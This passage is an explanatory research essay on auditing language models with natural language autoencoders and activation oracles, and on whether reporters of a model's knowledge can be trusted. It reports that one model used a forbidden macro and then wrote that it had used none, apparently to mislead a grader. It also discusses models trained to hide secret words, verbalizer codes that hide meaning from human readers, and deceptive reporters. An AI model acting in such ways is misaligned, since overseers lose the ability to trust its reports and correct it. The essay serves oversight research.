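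Auditors treat the descriptions as leads. For the model that answered an English message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian early and persistently, which made the researchers suspect its training data. There they found prompts translated into English but paired with replies left in the original language. In the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro after being told not to, and added a line saying it had used none. The descriptions at that line referred to misleading a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that researchers later found similar reasoning about a grader in Claude Opus 4.8, although neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading.

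### False claims and better reconstruction

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer confabulates. They had another model check its claims about the text. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about the theme were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For instance, given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true, so Anthropic's researchers read the descriptions for repeated themes and look for other evidence before relying on a description.

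Reconstruction training should discourage claims unrelated to the activation. If the verbalizer wrote the same thing about every activation, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, confirmed that training removes such claims by adding "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to each of Claude's starting guesses. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but fewer than 100 steps of reconstruction training removed it completely. When they instead had Claude weave a love of Carthage into the guesses, mentions of the city fell to 9% of descriptions after 100 steps and 0.6% after 200. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, so words that didn't help rebuild the activation left less room for useful ones.

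False claims can still support good reconstruction if they vary with the text. Zhang and Turner had Claude write starting guesses that were related to each snippet but false. The resulting NLA reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one that started normally, yet only 0.7% of its claims were plausible. Even with the normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reconstruction training. The predictor was a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and the false guesses nearly always quoted the last word of the snippet correctly. A few accurate words may account for much of the score, since an NLA trained only on the last paragraph of Claude's guesses still reached 0.67.

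*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) followed the same trend over the course of training, using three predictors. It combined the share of claims that the source text contradicted or didn't support with a count of writing defects in one index. The index's correlation with FVE was 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude models, so the increase may depend on the model or on the counting method.

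The descriptions also became more useful as they became less accurate. Lek and colleagues had a separate model answer questions, such as who had lent a book to whom, using either the right description or the description of a very similar text. The advantage of the right description roughly doubled early in training. Training rewards any wording that helps the reconstructor reconstruct the activation, whether or not the wording is true.

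Lek and colleagues think part of the problem is that the loss doesn't reward some kinds of information. Suppose an activation can point right, left, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four, but the average of right and left is zero, the same as the average of all four, so the reconstructor's best guess and its expected loss of 2 don't change. Their variant, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between right and up, "horizontal" tells the reconstructor that the original points right, and the verbalizer is rewarded.

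| Predictor | Training | Correct on classification questions | Unsupported or contradicted claims | Writing defects per description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 79.7% | 83.7% | 1.63 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Flow-NLA | 80.3% | 71.9% | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Standard | 84.2% | 77.8% | 1.38 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Flow-NLA | 83.8% | 60.8% | 0.89 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Standard | 77.5% | 81.3% | 1.50 |
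| Apertus-v1.5-8B | Flow-NLA | 78.4% | 72.8% | 0.75 |

Flow-NLA keeps the useful information and makes fewer false claims, but most of its claims still lack support. The measure of support may be too strict in one respect. A correct report that the predictor plans to end a line with "rabbit" could count as unsupported because the text so far doesn't mention a rabbit.

Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly during the last 50 steps of training. A language model judged the claims it could verify, and the verbalizer gained or lost reward accordingly. The verbalizer's claims about the text became substantially more accurate, but it became worse at detecting concepts that the researchers had inserted into the predictor's activations. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged. They also found that more reconstruction training can remove information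 that auditors want. Over the first 100 steps, the descriptions got better at reporting methods the predictor might have used on maths problems. They then got worse at this, while the reconstruction kept improving.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that better training can't fully solve this, because reconstruction tests only whether a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a description that first links an activation to apologetic words, such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and then claims that the model has decided to soften bad news. Those words may be enough for the reconstructor to locate the activation. If so, replacing the second claim with one that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new words shifted the rebuilt activation.

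Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was noisy. All the claims they deleted were about the text, not about what the predictor was doing with it. When deception is suspected, there is usually no other record to check a claim about the predictor against.

Kevin Denamganaï, in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved a related result: no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that a person reading an NLA's descriptions will learn the truth. The words of any NLA can be replaced according to a fixed code (for example, by swapping "safe" and "dangerous" everywhere), and the reconstructor can undo the code before it starts. Every reconstruction score then stays the same, but a person reading the descriptions gets the opposite message.

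Denamganaï also measured what readers can learn from real descriptions. Each reader ranked a true account of a conversation against fluent false ones, on a scale where 0% meant doing no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% meant ranking perfectly. For Qwen2.5-7B, readers of the descriptions scored 58% to 74% when they only had to tell which conversation an account belonged to. When the false accounts changed one or two claims about the same conversation, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12% for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B. The same model scored 92% to 100% when it read the transcripts.

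A private code between verbalizer and reconstructor doesn't seem to explain this failure. A reconstructor from a different family of NLAs, which had never trained with Qwen's verbalizer, did no worse than the original. Gemma's own reconstructor did better with Gemma's descriptions than an outside one in some tests, so that pair probably developed some conventions of its own. Denamganaï also tested whether the descriptions captured the predictor's processing, in this case whether a hint in the prompt had caused its answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

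### False words that work as codes

Private codes do appear in smaller experiments where the truth is known exactly. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Hiskias Dingeto trained small predictors on stories built from a template and read the activation partway through. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer described her at a market with a mirror and added that she went on to paint, although the story hadn't reached that point. The reconstruction from this description still scored 0.94 out of 1. Changing "mirror" to another false word made the reconstruction worse, while changing the correct name "Mia" made almost no difference. The verbalizer and reconstructor were using "market", "mirror" and "paint" as signals for something other than their meanings.

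Such codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's standard runs, and replacing the original reconstructor with an independent one revealed them. The rebuilt activation depended on 53% to 89% of the coded words with the original reconstructor, but only 8% to 23% with the independent one. It still depended on true words after the replacement.

The released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B has a different weakness. When Dingeto changed specific claims in its descriptions one at a time, only about 2% of 1,517 claims noticeably affected the reconstruction. The test is insensitive, so the true share is probably higher. Paraphrasing a description lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, but masking its content words lowered it drastically, which suggests that the reconstructor mostly uses the general meaning.

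Dingeto's remedy, RECAP, changes the predictor's training rather than that of the models that read its activations. Small linear classifiers predict chosen facts from the predictor's activations, and RECAP adds their errors to the predictor's loss, so the predictor learns to keep those facts in a form that a linear classifier can read. In the story experiments, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly almost every time, without codes. With Pythia-160M, about 44% of the chosen words that the verbalizer stated were in the text, compared with 6% without RECAP.

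A separate probe was more reliable than the text. Dingeto replaced true words in the descriptions with false ones, choosing those that least affected the reconstruction score. These false words lowered the score about 87% less than random false words did. A probe on the RECAP model still separated them from true words with an AUC of 0.95, while the probe on the ordinary model scored only 0.51.

The protection covers only the chosen facts, and most of it disappeared within 250 steps when training continued without the classifiers. Changing the stored facts barely affected the predictor's behaviour, so they may not count as knowledge by the standard of Christiano and colleagues. RECAP also changes the predictor it is meant to help people read. If trainers chose "the key is on the truck" as a fact to keep readable, the predictor would have to draw that conclusion, and an auditor would not learn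 whether it had done so before.

### Premises and conclusions

Some results suggest that descriptions can convey what a predictor worked out. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify an essay writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a book. With almost all of 32 wordings of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. The activations may have contained the native language itself, or only clues, such as missing articles, from which the verbalizer inferred it.

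The same doubt applies to *NLA thought anchors*, which reports that descriptions contain the predictor's answer more often when that answer is correct. The predictor may represent correct answers more clearly, or the verbalizer may be solving the problems itself, since problems the predictor gets right tend to be easier and a verbalizer with nearly the same abilities could solve them too. The answer also appears more often as the predictor gets closer to writing it. This fits the first explanation better, although later activations may also give the verbalizer more information for working out the answer.

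The depot log is an example of a case that the reconstruction score can't settle. Suppose, as a simplification, that an activation has three entries, which record whether the key is in box 3, whether box 3 is on the truck, and whether the predictor has concluded that the key is on the truck. If the predictor never combines the first two facts, the activation is (1, 1, 0). If the verbalizer writes "the key is on the truck" whenever it reads both premises, the reconstructor can learn to turn that sentence back into (1, 1, 0). The loss is then zero, even though the description contains a conclusion that the activation doesn't. Writing out both premises would score no better and would take up more of the description's limited length.

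The score does provide some pressure if the predictor draws the conclusion in half of these logs and not in the other half.

| What the verbalizer writes | Rebuilt when the conclusion is stored (1, 1, 1) | Rebuilt when it is not (1, 1, 0) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conclusion every time | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 |
| The conclusion if stored, otherwise the premises | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |
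| The premises if the conclusion is stored, otherwise the conclusion | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 |

Reconstruction rewards the verbalizer for describing stored and derived conclusions in different words, but the reward is the same if the two wordings are swapped. The reward is also tiny. If the entry that records the difference were one of 1,000 in the activation that varied equally, marking the difference would raise the FVE by only 0.001. Claude's starting guesses work against this reward, because Claude reads the log and writes down what a model would probably be thinking, which puts a third model's inferences in the training data from the start.

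The other checks don't help much. A judge with the log would accept "the key is on the truck", because the log implies it. Changing "truck" to "warehouse" in the description would make the reconstruction worse, because the reconstructor uses that sentence to recover the premises. An independent reconstructor might well do the same. Steering with the edited description could change the predictor's behaviour for the same reason. Reconstruction is therefore reasonable evidence that the predictor had information related to a claim, but not that it had drawn the conclusion.

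A better test would compare two activations that hold the same premises, only one of which also holds the conclusion. Researchers could run the same log through two versions of a predictor, one trained further to keep track of keys, and have the verbalizer describe the difference between their activations. The premises would largely cancel out. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that verbalizers can read such differences. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of models trained to conceal a secret word, and the descriptions revealed the word for most of the models. If the verbalizer wrote "the key is on the truck" about the difference, but didn't write it when neither version had drawn the conclusion, it would probably be reporting the predictor's inference rather than its own.

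## Oracles that learned not to report a word, and whether a reporter needs its own honesty guarantee

The checks on natural language autoencoders look for claims that the activations don't support, but reveal much less about what a reader leaves out. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Tobias Bersia and Tatiana Gaintseva, July 2026) describes oracles that became worse at naming a model's secret word after training on that model's activations. This matters because auditors might well train an oracle on the model they want to examine, hoping to make it a specialist.

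### An oracle for each secret

Bersia and Gaintseva used the word-guessing game from Cywiński and colleagues. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to each keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies gave clues without saying the word, while strict copies also learned to refuse when a user tried to extract it. Some copies trained only on the game and others on an equal mix of the game and ordinary conversation, which made 20 predictors.

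They then trained oracles on these predictors, each on the activations of a single one, and a base oracle on the original Qwen3-8B. Every oracle learned from the same general mix of questions, so only the source of the activations differed. To test the oracles, they recorded the predictors' activations in five situations and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?" These are the average scores for the cooperative predictors that trained only on the game:

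| What the predictor was doing | Base oracle | Oracles trained on other words | Oracle trained on the same word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking about the word without saying it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply, such as "I understand" | 68% | 4% | 0.4% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

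The predictors themselves wrote the word in at most 2.3% of their replies in any of these situations. Counting closely associated words, such as "tree" for "leaf", raises the scores for hints to 99%, 86% and 51%.

Training on any secret-keeping model lowered an oracle's accuracy on hints by about 23 points, and training on the same word lowered it by another 36. With neutral replies such as "I understand", nearly all the loss came from training on any secret-keeping model, whatever its word. An oracle could solve the clues in a hint, but a neutral reply contains none. The base oracle still named the word in 68% of cases with neutral replies, so the activations must have conveyed it. Oracles trained on other words almost never named it in those cases, which suggests that their 71% on hints came largely from solving the clues.

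The gap between the oracles was much smaller for the other predictors. For cooperative predictors trained on the mix, the hint scores were 78%, 73% and 66%. For strict predictors trained only on the game, they were 44%, 39% and 37%, and the oracle trained on "wave" did slightly better on its own word than the others did.

The best evidence that the blind spot concerns a particular word comes from a predictor with two secrets, leaf and moon. Bersia and Gaintseva gave its activations to several oracles and measured the probability that each assigned to each word. These are the averages for hints:

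| Oracle | "leaf" | "moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.060 | 0.320 |
| Trained on leaf | 0.011 | 0.239 |
| Trained on moon | 0.069 | 0.143 |

The leaf oracle gave "leaf" less than a fifth of the probability the base oracle gave it, but kept three-quarters of the probability for "moon". The moon oracle gave "moon" less than half of the base oracle's probability and did not lower the probability for "leaf". All of them read the same predictor, so the difference must come from the oracles' training.

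Bersia and Gaintseva don't identify the cause. One possibility is that the secret word was faintly present in nearly every activation the oracle was trained on but was never the right answer to a question. Training would then have taught the oracle to ignore the word.

Some of their other measurements fit this explanation. They subtracted the original model's average activation from each predictor's, passed the difference through the predictor's output layer, and checked where the secret word ranked among about 152,000 tokens. On unrelated prompts, four of the five words ranked between 352nd and 3,770th in the cooperative predictors trained only on the game. In each of the other three groups, four of the five ranked below 20,000th. The blind spot was therefore largest in the group where the word left the clearest trace on unrelated prompts. "Book" is an exception, because its oracle had a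 large blind spot even though the word ranked about 47,000th in the first group.

### Whether the oracle still held the word

An oracle that fails to name a word may have lost the information or may still have it internally. To check, Bersia and Gaintseva trained linear probes on the oracle's activations to pick which of the five words the predictor was hiding. At layer 33 (the layers run from 0 to 35), the probes were about 93% accurate on hints, compared with 20% for guessing. The accuracy was nearly the same for the base oracle and the others, so Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the word was still in the activations.

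This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the probes may have detected which predictor the activations came from. Bersia and Gaintseva raise this problem for a related set of probes, which read the predictors directly and were over 98% accurate even on unrelated questions. Fine-tuning leaves many traces in a model, and examples from the same fine-tuned copies appeared in both the training and test data. In another experiment, probes trained on one kind of predictor also worked on others with the same word, which partly addresses the problem. But those predictors had learned from similar conversations, so they could share traces other than the word.

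The probes inside the oracle have the same weakness and another, because they read activations averaged over the words of the oracle's answer. If an oracle nearly always answered "tree" when it read the leaf model, a probe could identify the leaf model from "tree", even if the oracle didn't represent "leaf" anywhere. The probes were also about 98% accurate at layer 4, but according to the method section, the predictor's activations enter the oracle at layer 18. If that is right, the information at layer 4 must have come from the prompt or from what the oracle had already written.

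Two other results support the claim better. When Bersia and Gaintseva passed the activations at layer 33 through the output layer, "leaf" ranked third in the base oracle for the leaf model's hints, between 15th and 367th in the oracles trained on other words, and 8,788th in the leaf oracle. The leaf oracle's ranking worsened relative to the base oracle's mainly in the later layers, as one would expect if it had detected the word and then failed to report it.

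They also removed only the weights that oracle training had added in layers 18 to 23. This made the secret word 1.5 to 3 times as likely. For "wave", the probability rose from 0.126 to about 0.37. So the oracle must still have had information from which it could produce the word. But they tried this only on each oracle's own word, with 20 hints per word. Removing those weights might have helped with any word, given how much the training had damaged the oracles in general.

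The study covers five words and one base model, so it doesn't show how common such blind spots are. An oracle with a blind spot may still be confident in its answers. On one set of hints from the leaf model, the leaf oracle gave its preferred answer an average probability of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for the base oracle, but it gave "leaf" only 0.28, compared with 0.63 for the base oracle.

### Error, omission and deception

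The simplest explanation for a wrong answer is that the reporter made an error, either because it never obtained the fact or because it combined the facts incorrectly. The other oracles' near-total failure on neutral replies could be such an error, because nobody has shown that they had picked up the word in a usable form.

In a learned omission, the reporter has information that its training keeps out of its answers. The leaf oracle is probably an example. Its probability for its own word fell in the two-secret test, which shows that training caused the failure. The experiment with the removed weights suggests that the information had reached the oracle.

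To deceive, the reporter must represent the true answer, represent that its own answer will mislead someone, and give that answer because it will mislead. The study doesn't test for this, and oracle training didn't reward misleading answers. The oracles also don't seem to have copied the predictors' secrecy. If they had, the strict predictors, which refused over 90% of demands for the word, would probably have produced the largest blind spots, but they produced very small ones.

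An auditor should respond differently to errors, omissions and possible deception. More training data may fix an error. An omission calls for a reader with a different training history, and the base oracle did very well in this case. If a reporter might be deceptive, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on its answers.

None of this would matter much if a reporter only passed on what it read. Once it can reason, its answer depends on what it has concluded and how it was trained to respond. The reporter was trained to reveal what the predictor knows, but its trainers now have to find out what the reporter knows. They could train a second reporter to read the first, but if the second can also reason, they would have to find out what it knows too.

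Bersia and Gaintseva in effect took one step of this process when they probed their oracles. They could stop there because they had chosen the secret words themselves. Demski's argument that extra true answers are harmless doesn't help an auditor here, because the oracle reported too little.

### Readers with nothing to withhold

One way to end the regress is to use a reporter that is too small to be dishonest, such as a linear probe. A probe can be wrong, and it can combine two facts that the predictor never combined, but it has no other conclusion that it could have reported instead. People still have to trust the labels and test the probe on new cases.

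The drawback is that someone must know what to ask. The probes in the oracle study chose from five words the researchers already had. An auditor who suspects a model has a secret but doesn't know what it is can't label the training examples. A small reader may also lack the capacity to translate the predictor's concepts into human ones. As the reader grows, the guarantee gradually weakens, because even a modest network has intermediate results that may never reach its output.

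Another option is to let the predictor do nearly all the reporter's computation. Christiano and colleagues' baseline design did this by making the reporter a second output, or head, of the predictor. A reader's comment on *Is ELK enough?* describes a fuller version, in which shared layers do most of the computation and three small heads use the results, one to predict, one to plan actions and one to report. The hope is that the shared layers contain almost all the relevant knowledge, so that the reporting head has little to work out and people have to trust only a small new part.

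A reporter with a small head can still rely on a lot of inference. A good predictor of human affairs already needs a model of how people think, and Christiano and colleagues consider it almost inevitable that a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would reuse that model. The head could then be a human simulator with very few weights of its own, because the shared layers would do the simulating. They warn against sharing weights just to make the reporter learn quickly, since this could favour imitation of people over honest answers. Preventing the reuse wouldn't solve the problem, because a reporter could still learn to simulate people on its own.

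Sharing with the planner addresses a different regress, in which even a perfectly honest reporter needs ever more general questions. *Is ELK enough?* describes a plan that feeds the SmartVault's sensors exactly what they would have shown if nobody had done anything. As with a screen in front of the camera, the predictor can stop tracking the real diamond. Here it can also reuse the real diamond's variable for the diamond in the false data, so a perfect translator answers "yes" when asked whether the diamond is in the vault. Asking whether anyone has tampered with the sensors would expose this plan.

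But the next plan might build an AI smarter than the predictor. The predictor might foresee that the cameras will show a diamond without working out how, much as a chess player facing Magnus Carlsen can expect to lose without predicting the moves. The predictor may then have no variable for tampering, and people would have to ask whether the plan builds something that could tamper. The post gives no reason to think that this would be the last question they need to ask.

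The commenter replied that the planner has information about why it chose the plan, so the reporter should have access to the planner's computation as well. The post's writer agreed that the examples wouldn't really apply to such a system, and described the post as a result about reporters without access to the planner. Giving the reporter this access stops the regress at the layers it shares with the planner, as long as those layers contain the reasons for the plan. But this requires developers to control how they build and train the whole system, which an outside auditor of a finished model can't do.

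### Checking what a capable reporter leaves out

Most researchers who work on decoder models let the reporter reason, then check its claims by other means, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced the unexpected Russian replies to the training data. The regress then ends at evidence that the reporter didn't produce. This is sensible when such evidence exists, and it doesn't require proof that the reporter is honest.

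When a reporter omits something, however, the researchers have no claim to follow up. They could test for omissions by planting a known secret in a copy of the predictor and checking whether the reporter finds it. The two-secret experiment shows that a reporter could pass this test and still have a blind spot for the actual secret. Someone who planted "moon" to test the leaf oracle would have found that it retained most of its ability to read that word, and might have trusted it when it failed to mention "leaf".

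Comparing several reporters with different training would help. In the study, the base oracle and the oracles trained on other words would usually have disagreed with the leaf oracle about the leaf model's hints, which would have shown the auditor where to look. This is similar to Christiano and colleagues' emergency plan of training many reporters and taking any single alarm seriously. It requires more training, produces more false alarms, and fails if all the reporters share the same gap.

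Starting an oracle from a version of the model without the secret doesn't prevent the problem. Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles all started from the original Qwen3-8B, and reading a secret-keeping model during training was enough to harm them.

### Eliciting knowledge from the reporter

The other natural response is to treat the reporter as a new predictor and elicit its knowledge in turn. Christiano and colleagues describe such a recursion for a predictor that contains a learner. Suppose the predictor identifies the kinds of objects involved, then trains a special-purpose model to simulate them quickly. That inner model may contain information found nowhere else, so the reporter needs an inner reporter to read it.

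The outer reporter could create the inner one by using an honest elicitation method. It could also train the inner one to answer as a person would, which Christiano and colleagues call the meta-human-simulator. Both score equally well on questions people can check. Imitating a person is easier, so nothing in training favors the honest method.

They tentatively suggest three possible solutions. First, people could try to identify the inner learner during training and apply the elicitation method to it themselves, and the outer reporter would then learn from their answers. Second, the reporter could supply a certificate with each answer, giving evidence of how the answer was produced. If the fastest function that answers many checkable questions well were known to be honest, showing that an answer came from that function would be a reason to believe it. Third, a good enough training rule might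 automatically pass its preference for honesty on to any inner learner, but they don't find this particularly plausible for any of the penalties they considered.

The recursion can also branch, turning one elicitation problem into two smaller ones. A predictor might use an inner model to choose what to write in a scratch space, and the procedure it runs there might build up its own knowledge. Christiano and colleagues have very little idea how hard this will be. They set it aside because handling the recursion means applying an elicitation method repeatedly, and no method yet works even once.

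The same approach could apply to a chain of reporters, each reading the one before. Whether the chain ends depends mainly on how large each reporter has to be. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor has 8 billion weights and each reporter needs a tenth as many as the model it reads. The sixth reporter has 8,000 weights, which is small enough for a linear probe, and all six together add only 11% to the predictor's size. But if each has an independent 95% chance of being honest, the chance that all six are honest is 0.95⁶, or about 74%. With Activation Oracles, the chain would never end, because an oracle is as large as the model it reads. Reporters can also shrink the least in the hardest cases, where the translations are most complicated.

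### An overseer that knows more

Before the 2021 report, Christiano had approached the problem from the opposite direction, asking what it would take for a reporter to know at least as much as the system it oversees. Arbital's *Informed oversight* illustrates the basic difficulty with an overseer *B* that rewards another agent *A* for its output *y*. The goal is for *A* to maximise some true value *U*(*y*), but *B* can reward only its own estimate, *B*(*y*). If the estimate already accounts for everything *A* could use to predict the estimate's errors, then seeking the reward is the same for *A* as seeking the true value.

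Being smarter than *A* isn't enough to ensure this. Plagiarism, the classic example, is easy to commit and hard to detect from the text alone. An agent that copied a passage has the source in its computation, while a much cleverer overseer may never have read that source. The overseer needs access to what the agent computed and some way to understand it, which a reporter is meant to provide.

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define an overseer that would always be well enough informed. The overseer is written *A*[*C*] because it can be built with *C*, the computation it oversees, in mind. People learn what the overseer believes by asking it, but they consider every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to *C*, such as asking it questions, inferring its beliefs from its chess moves, or working out which facts its behaviour depends on. The overseer is universal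 if, for every *C*, its answers are at least as well informed as any of the beliefs attributed to *C*.

A method of attributing beliefs counts as reasonable only if it doesn't do the "hard work" itself. The same distinction separates a reader from a reasoner, and Christiano can only illustrate it with examples. Someone could credit a program that always outputs "yes" with believing a difficult theorem, but the interpretation would contain all the mathematics.

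To compare two sets of beliefs, the definition takes the point of view of a particular judge. Let 𝔼[*X*] be the judge's best estimate of a quantity *X*, and let 𝔼¹[*X*] and 𝔼²[*X*] be the estimates of the overseer and of *C*. The overseer's beliefs dominate those of *C* if

𝔼[*X* | *Φ*] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[*X*] | *Φ*]

for every *X* and for any suitable information *Φ* about the two sets of estimates. In words, whatever the judge learns about both, the judge's best guess is still whatever they expect the overseer to say. If *X* is whether a diamond is in the vault, and the judge hears that the overseer puts the probability at 0.9 and *C* puts it at 0.2, the judge settles on 0.9.

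A reporter that met this standard could make its own inferences as well as read the predictor's. In one of Christiano's examples, *C* searches for rules that fit past data, then answers questions by making deductions from them. An overseer with the same data can check that the rules explain it, conclude that they are probably true, and repeat the deductions to reach all of *C*'s conclusions itself. Given the depot log, such an overseer would know that the key was on the truck, whether or not the predictor had combined the two facts. That would prevent a surprise, but it wouldn't tell an auditor what the predictor had worked out.

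The leaf oracle clearly fails the universality standard. Universality concerns what the overseer says when asked, so a word the oracle represents internally but doesn't report doesn't count in its favour. The base oracle could name the word from the same activations, so it is reasonable to attribute knowledge of the word to the predictor. Universality requires both competence and honesty, so a universal overseer doesn't need a second reporter to reveal what it is withholding.

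The regress ends instead with the judge, who has to be justified in trusting the overseer. The definition requires the overseer to know everything the judge knows, and a debate that one person finds trustworthy may not satisfy another who has different information. Christiano regards the dependence on a judge as a flaw in the definition and hopes that a better account of justified belief will remove it. The judge's trust could also be mistaken, since the definition implies only that the judge doesn't expect *C* to outwit the overseer.

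The overseer also has to be somewhat more powerful than the system it oversees. Christiano hoped that a constant factor would be enough, so that an overseer with *k* times the computation of *C* would dominate it. Overseeing the overseer as well would then take *k*² times the computation of *C*, which is 1.21 times if *k* is 1.1 and 100 times if *k* is 10. Nobody has shown that either value of *k* is achievable.

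The hardest computations to dominate are those that work well for reasons nobody can follow. Christiano imagines one that simulates, atom by atom, a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. An overseer would have to work out which patterns of atoms are Alice and Bob and what the simulation implies about them. This is the translation problem from the 2021 report. Christiano hoped that finding the link between atoms and people would not be much harder than finding the physical laws, because a simulation that explains facts about people must already contain part of that link.

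For real neural networks, Christiano suggests giving the overseer the network's weights and activations throughout training, as hints about what it is computing, but he doubts that any practical version would be universal without further ideas. The oracle study gives another reason for caution, because constant exposure to one model's activations apparently taught the oracles to ignore that model's secret. Training an overseer on many versions of a network with different secrets might prevent this, since no single secret would always be present. Bersia and Gaintseva say future experiments should vary, among other things, the range of concepts in an oracle's training.
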